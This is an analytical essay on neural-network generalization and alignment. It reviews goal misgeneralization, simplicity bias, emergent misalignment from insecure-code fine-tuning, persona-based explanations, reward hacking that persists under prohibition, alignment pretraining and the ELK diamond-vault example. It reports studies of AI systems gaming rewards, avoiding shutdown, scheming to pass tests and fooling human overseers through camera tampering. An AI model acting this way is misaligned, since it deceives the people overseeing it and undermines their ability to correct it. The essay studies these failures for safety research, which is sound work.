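Ties test premise 2 most directly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied them in games using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it achieves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, though it got the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident.

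They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what earned the reward in training. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour, a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal and a mixture of policies that pursue none. If the goal-pursuing mixture makes the behaviour more probable and the agent still earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, they used this comparison to estimate the probability that a policy was pursuing a goal. The estimate was 0.9999 for a policy that headed for the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

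Another experiment shows that the actor and the critic, two components of the training method, learned different rules from the same reward on the same levels, and that neither rule was about the coin. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it reached it and kept going right.

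The amount of evidence needed to correct such a rule varies. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

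These experiments support premise 2 better than premise 3. People who had seen only the training levels might also have guessed that the aim was to reach the end. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues call this a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines. People could reasonably disagree about that, so the human prior doesn't determine a single answer in such cases either.

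### Why networks prefer simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built data in which each example is a list of numbers, several of which each reveal the label on their own. One of these is simple, because a single threshold separates the two classes. The others are more complex, because the classes alternate in five bands and separating them takes four thresholds.

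Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on these data and then shuffled one sort of number at a time between examples. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex ones changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them and one simple number. The networks were able to learn the complex numbers, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, found the simple solution, which left little error to correct. The researchers also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer trained on a simplified version of these data, the weights on the simple input grow while those on the complex input stay close to their random starting values.

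The same thing happened with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, and four standard image networks relied only on the digit. One of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digits.

This preference held even when the simple number was less accurate. In another data set, the simple number was right 95% of the time, while each complex number, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new examples. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, also relied on the simplest feature alone. In Bayesian terms, the networks behaved as if their prior against the complex rule outweighed the evidence for it.

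It is less certain how far simplicity bias explains failures on real photos. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but current networks have many more. Networks can also favor features for reasons other than simplicity. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game that rewarded it only for opening chests, using levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect useless ones. They suggest that it learned to pursue keys because keys came up more often than rewards.

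The ResNet-50 copies that differed only in their random seed failed in different ways, although a shared preference for simplicity should make all networks fail alike. D'Amour and colleagues also compared pairs of these copies on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in varied settings. The pairs disagreed on 50.9% of these photos, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. Pairs of copies of a larger network trained on far more data disagreed on 25.3% and 9.4%, respectively. In the same paper, ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test.

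These findings are compatible. When one feature is much simpler than the others, the bias probably leads the model to learn the same feature every time, but when several are about equally easy, the result can depend on the random seed. That changes premise 2 slightly, since the rule the model learns may depend on an arbitrary number, which nobody would consider a reason to prefer that rule.

### Ordinary accuracy usually carries over

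Over many distribution shifts, a network's ordinary test score is a very good guide to its score after the shift. It would be a poor guide if biases often led networks astray in their own separate ways. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two scores on variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and on satellite images, wildlife photos and a task of judging how objects are positioned. The correlations held across architectures, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier papers proposing new benchmarks had seen the same linear pattern. For shifts like these, an engineer who wants a more robust model can mostly just build a more accurate one, without needing a human prior.

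But accuracy can fall sharply under a shift even when ordinary and shifted scores are strongly correlated. The larger network that D'Amour and colleagues tested beat ResNet-50 on both ordinary photos (86.2% to 75.9%) and ObjectNet (52.0% to 25.9%), consistent with the correlation, but both did badly on ObjectNet. They describe networks as brittle under shifts that people do not find challenging, which suggests a weakness that networks share but people do not. The correlation is also little help in comparing copies of a network with almost the same ordinary score. Among the ResNet-50 copies, the correlation between ordinary and ObjectNet scores was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

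The correlation can also weaken or reverse. Miller and colleagues report weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of photos and for a tissue classification task. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift. This happened with both the newsgroup classifiers and the x-ray networks trained on unequal hospitals. The difference is probably that many natural shifts make every feature somewhat less reliable, while moving the x-ray networks to Indiana makes one very useful feature worthless.

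### Networks may already have the right feature

Another reply is that the networks learned the right feature but gave it too little weight. A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier layers. Suppose one output is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network answers "landbird" even though an earlier layer recognised the bird. Retraining the last layer on photos where each kind of bird appears equally often on each background lowers the background's weight, because the background no longer predicts the label.

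*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The method rests on the claim that ordinary training already teaches networks the relevant features well enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on realistic medical data. They agree that it can improve accuracy in the worst group, but found that it remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

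This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' proof, in which the weights on the complex input barely moved. Pretraining probably explains the difference. Waterbirds networks usually start from weights learned on a large and varied photo collection, where recognising birds was already useful, while the networks in the proof started from random weights. Pretraining on human text might likewise give language models many useful features. "How human is the prior of a network trained on human text?" examines this possibility.

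If so, premise 3 needs a narrower reading for these systems. People would reject how the network weighs its features, and they can correct that weighting with a small, well-chosen set of examples.

### Where a human prior would have to act

Group DRO and last-layer retraining already use a human prior, because someone has to suspect the background before sorting photos by it. The suspicion need not be precise. In a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people were women, and ordinary training with a strong penalty on large weights scored 37.8% in the worst group. Group DRO scored 86.7% when Sagawa and colleagues grouped the photos by sex, and still scored 78.9% when they used lipstick and four irrelevant features, such as glasses, instead. Similarly, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes training a classifier to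 ignore the direction from which an x-ray was taken, which improved its results at outside hospitals.

None of this helps with a feature nobody suspects. Zech and colleagues found that networks could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient x-rays from its emergency department x-rays with 100% accuracy. They learned only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

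People may not need to name a suspected spurious feature in advance if they can see which features a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier to online workers with no expertise in machine learning and asked them to delete words that should not matter. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the outside web pages, which the workers had never seen. The workers largely agreed on what to delete. Of about 200 deleted words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers. In this small case, human judgments of plausibility improved generalization, though it worked because the features were words, which people can interpret. The section "How good human priors are" covers useful features that people cannot interpret.

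Imitative generalization would let people intervene earlier, by judging the text that explains the data. Labellers would presumably find a text about cloudy patches in the lungs more plausible than one about metal tokens. But as with the ink marks, a plausible text would also have to explain why the hospital predicts the label so well. Most of Mount Sinai's x-rays came from portable machines, which doctors order for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Labellers who knew this would not expect Indiana to have Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate.

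Even with a good text, the last step still depends on a network's bias. The Waterbirds network made its errors on familiar kinds of photo. It had trained on all four pairings of bird and background, though in different proportions from the test photos, which showed each kind of bird equally often on land and water. If D* had the same mix as the training photos, a network trained on a random sample of it with perfect human labels could still get four in ten photos wrong in its worst group. A check of 100 random answers would find about three mistakes, and people would have to notice what those mistakes had in common.

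## How human is the prior of a network trained on human text?

Most of the networks in the previous section learned from labelled photos or from rewards in a game, but a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Developers call this stage pretraining. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Christiano's 2020 proposal to learn the prior was about networks fitted to D from scratch. The tendencies he objected to, such as a preference for small weights, have no obvious connection with what people find plausible.

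The rival view is that pretraining already gives a model much of a human prior as a by-product. To predict human text well, a model must learn which distinctions people draw. It should therefore be more likely than an untrained network to connect the word "husky" with the animal rather than the snow, as people do. If this holds generally, premise 3 is false for language models, and their developers no longer have the problem that imitative generalization is meant to solve.

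Whether Premise 3 holds depends on what counts as a "human" way of extending a rule. A model's generalization is human-like if a person who had learned from the same examples would extend them in the same way, predictable if people who saw the examples would have expected the result, and human-endorsed if people would stand by it on reflection. Suppose a shopkeeper teaches an apprentice to overcharge tourists, and the apprentice later starts stealing from the till. Many apprentices would do the same, and a neighbour could have predicted it, but nobody would approve of it. Premise 3 concerns only endorsement, so evidence that models generalize in human-like or predictable ways does not refute it.

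### Alien motives and image classifiers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, discussed the rival view in a December 2025 talk, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, speaking for himself. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As he restates their case, current methods will produce AIs with a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. On their view, such an AI will most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent one will be able to take over and create it.

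Natural selection, an important comparison for Yudkowsky and Soares, favoured people who left descendants, but people now use contraception. Carlsmith replies that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make it a motive. A language model does have concepts of goodness, badness and many kinds of human character, which training can use directly. This resembles the reply that Waterbirds networks already contain a bird feature and only need to give it more weight.

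Carlsmith still thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about strange motives. One of his examples is a transcript, published by OpenAI, in which a model repeats garbled phrases about "illusions" and "watchers" while reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. But he argues that anyone who takes such transcripts as evidence of alien motives should also count the many times models behave like ordinary, decent assistants.

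He mainly objects to the conclusion that alien motives lead to catastrophe. A model with alien motives will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but those may not be the inputs that matter, and the strange behaviour may not be catastrophic. He compares this to image classifiers, which handle many unfamiliar photos decently even though someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier calls it a school bus, a mistake no person would make.

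This argument mostly challenges premise 4, that the difference between the network's bias and people's matters for safety, and accepts much of premise 3. The experiments on image models support the analogy only on average, since the x-ray networks did worse on inputs from another hospital, which are the ones that would matter. Whether "decently" is good enough depends on how much harm one bad answer would do.

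An audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that a classifier only sorts the inputs it receives, while a more capable AI may search through many possible actions for the best one. Carlsmith agreed that intense search makes generalization more worrying. A network that labels ordinary cats correctly might produce something bizarre as the most catlike picture possible, although he noted that ChatGPT draws a cat. He hopes that safe behaviour can consist of refusing certain actions rather than maximizing anything. An honest person refuses to tell a lie even if it would prevent five later ones, so someone with a slightly different idea of honesty would only refuse a slightly different set of actions. He accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term result could still search for ways around its rules.

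The concession about search also applies to Christiano and Barnes's search for a Z. Both a human prior and a pretrained network's prior are safer to use for judging ordinary candidates than as targets for strong optimization.

Carlsmith's other large concession concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well under test so that people will trust it later. Without scheming, he thinks generalization is relatively easy to study, since researchers can train a model, try it on new kinds of input and see what it does. A schemer would make those tests misleading, so developers would first have to rule out scheming by some other means. When asked about a rushed switch to a new kind of AI, he agreed that safety methods developed on current systems might not carry over. A human-like prior that comes from pretraining might not carry over either, if future systems learn much less from human text.

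### The same examples given to people and to models

Giving people and models the same examples is the most direct way to test whether models generalize as humans do. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. Someone who sees 16 might accept 17 because it is close, or 64 because both are powers of two. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found that people move flexibly between rules and similarity, while language models rely more on mathematical rules. People also generalized from a single example, but the models needed more.

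The difference seems to reverse in grammar. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended a pattern in an essentially all-or-nothing way, while the models, to the extent that they succeeded, relied on similarity of meaning. So a simple adjustment, such as a weaker preference for rules, would probably not make models human-like. These results do not show that the models are wrong, since a player who accepted 17 might decide on reflection that powers of two were the better guess.

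People also make poor predictions about where models will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. People's judgments followed a consistent pattern, but the models' successes did not match it. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. These models are now old, but the finding is a reason to treat predictability and ability as separate properties.

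### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The best-known evidence against the rival view is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advice to use violence for quick money. They called this emergent misalignment.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives it as 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The controls show that the spread came from what the code implied, not from fine-tuning on code in general. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had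 this effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model separately on secure code and on insecure code, with 5,400 examples and two random seeds. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker threatened the person with a gun and then killed them.

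GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion weights, and across all the models the size of the effect correlated with model size at 0.67. Scale therefore did not fix this problem, although a larger network and more data improved the image classifiers.

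Insecure code may also be an unusually weak trigger for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B had an emergent misalignment rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice but showed none after training on insecure code. Medical advice is closer to the everyday questions used in the tests, so it is less surprising that misalignment spread further.

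A benchmark with stricter controls confirms that the content of the answers matters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data, so writing malware, for example, did not count as misalignment for a model trained on insecure code. The controls showed almost no misalignment. They trained each model only once per dataset, so their results do not show how much the outcome depends on the seed.

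Humans don't endorse any of this spread, since nobody who asks for insecure code wants a model that threatens people. It wasn't predictable either, since Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. It is harder to tell whether the spread is human-like, but according to the leading explanation, in one sense it is.

### Choosing a character from the text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest version of this explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate the many characters who appear in human text, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training picks out and refines one character, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about who the assistant is. To predict how training on an example will generalize, one should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

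This is Bayes' rule with characters as the hypotheses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest assistant would insert a security hole without being asked 1% of the time, a malicious one would do so 50% of the time, and the odds before training are 10,000 to 1 in favour of honesty. Each example of an unrequested security hole shifts the odds toward malice by a factor of 50. The odds of honesty fall to 200 to 1 after one example and 4 to 1 after two. After three, the odds are 12.5 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters are equally likely to write it, so the odds stay at 10,000 to 1 in favour of honesty.

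This accounts well for inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on the same insecure code but add an explicit request for it to the prompt. The model then no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to be a bully when adults praise bullying, but learns to act when adults praise the child's performance as a bully in a school play. The model's generalization here is human-like and predictable. It is also close to what people would endorse, because they would agree that following an explicit request is not a sign of malice.

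*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) reports a result that separates the standards more clearly. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s and the 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain the result by treating the old names as evidence that the assistant lives in the nineteenth century. A reader of a page of old bird names might well guess its date correctly, so the result is predictable once somebody suggests the explanation. But a modern birdwatcher who adopted the old names would still say there are 50 states, and nobody would endorse 38 as the number today.

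Pretraining teaches a model which words are likely to come next in a text, so its prior covers the authors and characters who might have produced that text. Christiano and Barnes instead want people to judge which account of the world is true and which instructions are sensible. The pretrained prior contains a great deal of information about people, but people haven't approved it. It includes villains, cranks and fictional computers that kill their crews, because people write about them.

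### Where the character explanation falls short

Some evidence for this explanation comes from inside the networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that rises in misaligned models. Strengthening the feature increased misalignment, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. Marks and colleagues add that the same feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found much stronger misalignment in models fine-tuned on the answers of an evil character than in models fine-tuned on incorrect advice, which showed almost none.

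Other evidence fits less well. If the examples simply updated the odds between two characters, thousands of them would make the malicious character practically certain, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers to at most a fifth of the original questions. A careless but well-meaning programmer would also explain the insecure code, and most people would probably consider that character before a murderous one. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before any wider misalignment appeared. If a model wrote insecure code because it had taken on a malicious character, the insecure code and the wider misalignment should have appeared at about the same time. The models seem to have learned a narrow rule first, and it spread only with further training.

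Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that models take on an evil character. They used models' internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 chat prompts was from the average training example. After harmful fine-tuning, answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to be more evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. These figures come from each model's best layer, though the pattern also appeared in many other layers. The trend disappeared when they instructed a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it.

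They also rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. For example, a function about eligibility to donate blood contained the same false medical claim as the original answer. Changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A person who had learned to give dangerous medical advice would probably not become half as dangerous because the advice was written as a function, so this looks like a bias of the network and not a human one.

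The evidence is also mixed on whether there is one internal "evil" direction. In the model Olmo, Li and colleagues found that the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. Domingues and colleagues similarly found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and they consider the cause unresolved.

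These findings can be partly reconciled if a model has learned many bad characters from human text, and training data in different formats may bring out different ones. But this makes the explanation much less useful for prediction, because developers need to know what the network treats as similar to predict which character a dataset will bring out. The format experiment suggests that this can differ from what people treat as similar.

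Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look like any character's. A model may answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradict itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, or comply with a harmful request after seeing a string of near-gibberish. They suggest that the model is trying to play a sensible character and failing, as a limited author might. They may be right, but the explanation is hard to refute, since almost any strange answer could be a failed performance. The reason for the failure hardly matters for premise 3, because a user who gets an answer that people would reject is no better off if the character the model was trying to play was human-like.

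### Predicting the spread by measurement

People can predict some of this spread after measuring it in other models. The straight line that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy turns out to have a counterpart for behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. They used the formula

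$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where *p* is the rate of the behaviour in each subject. Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β shows how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and α sets its starting level. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 31% of questions in another subject. At 84% on medical questions the other rate would be about 54%, and at 98% it would be about 77%.

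For each pair of subjects, the models fell close to the same line, even though Falcon Mamba has a different type of architecture from the others. Training for longer or penalizing large weights mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Updating only the last few layers did reduce the slope for unsafe answers. For the spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers and 0.63 when they updated only the first three.

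The shared line gives the rival view some support. The models had different architectures but all learned from human text, which may well be the common cause, although the experiment did not vary that text. Flattery spread almost perfectly from one topic to another. A model that learned to flatter people about legal questions did so about as often about finance, as one would expect of a human flatterer.

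Unsafe advice was harder to predict. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers, compared with 94% for flattery. Even the flattery prediction is not the kind of foresight the rival view needs, because it required training several models, measuring them and fitting a curve. A labeller could not have made it by reading the medical examples. A reliable forecast would still be useful, because developers could reject a dataset before training a large model on it, but it would not make the spread of a bad habit acceptable.

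### Habits that leave their context

In the insecure-code experiments, a habit spread to other subjects. A habit can also spread to situations where the model is told to behave otherwise. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of reward hacking that Anthropic published in November 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests but does not work. The model learned to reward hack in reinforcement learning under one set of instructions and continued under instructions that explicitly prohibited it. Domingues and colleagues list the same study among those in which reward hacking led to wider misalignment.

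Zhao and colleagues also mention a less serious case at OpenAI. Training rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures when it was told to be nerdy, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

To find out when this happens, they fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including mentioning goblins and reward hacking, each under 15 sets of instructions, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each set of instructions moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further the instructions moved it, the more the new habit was limited to those instructions. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, probably because the default character is already a helpful assistant.

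As a rough human parallel, an actor can play a thief without stealing, while someone who steals at work has revealed something about their character. But the models were worse than people at continuing to follow an instruction. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then explicitly told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, compared with none before training.

Penalizing changes in the model's behaviour under a reference set of instructions during training could prevent much of the spread. In reinforcement learning, this reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under all the instructions tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. People chose what should stay the same, so this is another case in which outside judgment corrected the network's generalization. "How good human priors are" covers methods that remove unwanted concepts during training.

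### Changing the prior by changing the text

If a language model's prior comes from its pretraining text, people should be able to improve it by choosing the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

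| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices on questions with matching added documents | Misaligned choices on questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the questions in the last column, so the fall from 40% to 6% is evidence that the good behaviour spread beyond the situations in the documents. Unlike emergent misalignment, this is a generalization that people would endorse. The effect persisted after the models were trained as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at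 most four percentage points.

With two options, a model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45% rate does not show that ordinary text creates a strong inclination to misbehave. The test also measures which action a small model selects in a written scenario, not what it does when it has tools and a long task. After the later training, the model pretrained with the added documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, so the prior from pretraining evidently interacts with later training in unexpected ways.

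Still, this is probably the strongest evidence for the rival view, though it also changes what the disagreement is about. The improvement came from people deciding what sort of AI the model should read about and having other language models write roughly 7.5 million documents to match, not from existing human writing, which includes many stories about murderous machines. Developers can therefore put human judgments into a network's prior without searching for a Z, but someone still has to make those judgments.

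Some of the judgments may be impossible to express through examples of good behaviour. Suppose there are two possible characters, a well-meaning AI and a pretender that behaves well only until it can safely do otherwise. A story in which an AI behaves well fits both, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Stories in which the AI passes up a tempting opportunity to misbehave help more. If the pretender would take each opportunity with a probability of 10%, it would pass up 20 in a row with a probability of about 12%, so 20 such stories shift the odds by a factor of about eight towards the well-meaning AI. But no number of stories lowers the odds of a pretender that waits for a situation none of them describes.

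## Questions people cannot check: true answers or believable ones

People could see most of the bad generalizations described so far. Anyone can tell that a photo shows a husky on grass or that a reply recommends violence, so developers can collect such cases and retrain the model. The strongest support for Premise 4, that the difference between a network's bias and people's judgment matters for safety, comes from cases where this remedy fails. This happens when people train a model on questions they can answer and then use it on questions they cannot, because they may never notice which rule it learned.

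In 2020, Christiano introduced the term "inaccessible information" for the answers to such questions. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives them checkable information also gives them this information correctly. For example, a model that learns to predict tomorrow may also predict next month. All other information is inaccessible. People can check what Alice says next but not what she is thinking. They can also check whether an argument convinces them, but not always whether it is correct.

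A model can use inaccessible information without reporting it. A model that predicts Alice's words well probably represents something about her thoughts, because her thoughts explain her words, but nothing in its training makes it describe them. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained there on a few hundred days of observations could predict the planets' positions many days ahead, but people would not learn about gravity from the predictions alone.

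Ignoring whatever nobody can check would be harmful. Christiano compares it to a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which compares two versions of something on an easily measured number. The company would ruin its code and lose its customers' goodwill because the tests would not measure the damage. He worries that AI systems that use inaccessible information would outcompete people who cannot use it. Such a system would only need some measurable long-term goal that rewards gaining influence, while people would need to know specifically how well things are really going.

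### A camera that still shows the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's security equipment. Its predictor uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. A video of the diamond on its pedestal looks the same whether the diamond is there or somebody has tampered with the camera.

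The predictor must have computed that the tampering would happen, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. To extract it, developers could train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious.

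The reporter could learn either of two rules from these cases. Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator if it translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. They call it the human simulator if it answers with what a person watching the predicted video would believe. When people are right about every training case, the two reporters give identical answers.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when a plan can fool people. Suppose that a person who sees the diamond on camera is 99.9% sure it is there, and that the AI is considering two plans. Plan A locks the doors, which gives the diamond a 90% chance of staying on its pedestal, in view of the camera. Plan B feeds an old recording to the camera and leaves the doors open. The camera then has a 99% chance of showing the diamond, but a thief will almost certainly take it. The direct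 translator gives plan A a 90% chance of keeping the diamond and plan B almost none. The human simulator gives plan A 90% and plan B 99%, so an AI that relies on it chooses plan B.

The wrong rule is a safety problem and not just a source of errors. Random mistakes by the reporter would make some plans look worse than they are and others better. But the human simulator is wrong exactly when people would be wrong, so a search for plans it rates highly will find plans that people wrongly think are good, even though nobody designed the AI to deceive.

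More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues think adding them is worthwhile, but they don't want to rely on this approach because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

### Why the believable answer may be easier to learn

When the two reporters agree on all the training answers, the network's bias determines which one it learns, as with the dog rule and the snow rule. If people make mistakes in those answers, the data favour the human simulator because it reproduces them. A few such mistakes could outweigh even a strong prior for honest answers, as four mislabelled poodles on snow outweighed the human prior for the dog rule.

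In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano describes a broader version of the second rule, which he calls the instrumental policy. A model with this policy gives whatever answer scores best in training. If people score answers instead of writing them, the model gives answers they will score highly. He contrasts this with the intended policy of answering honestly to the best of the model's ability.

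He argues that the instrumental policy could be easier to learn because an AI that deals with people already has to predict them. It can use the same ability to work out which answer people want, but it may have to learn something new to put its own view of the world into words. Suppose a network's bias halves a rule's prior odds for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the instrumental policy takes 1,000 bits on top of what the network already contains and the intended policy takes 1,020, the prior odds favour the instrumental policy by 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

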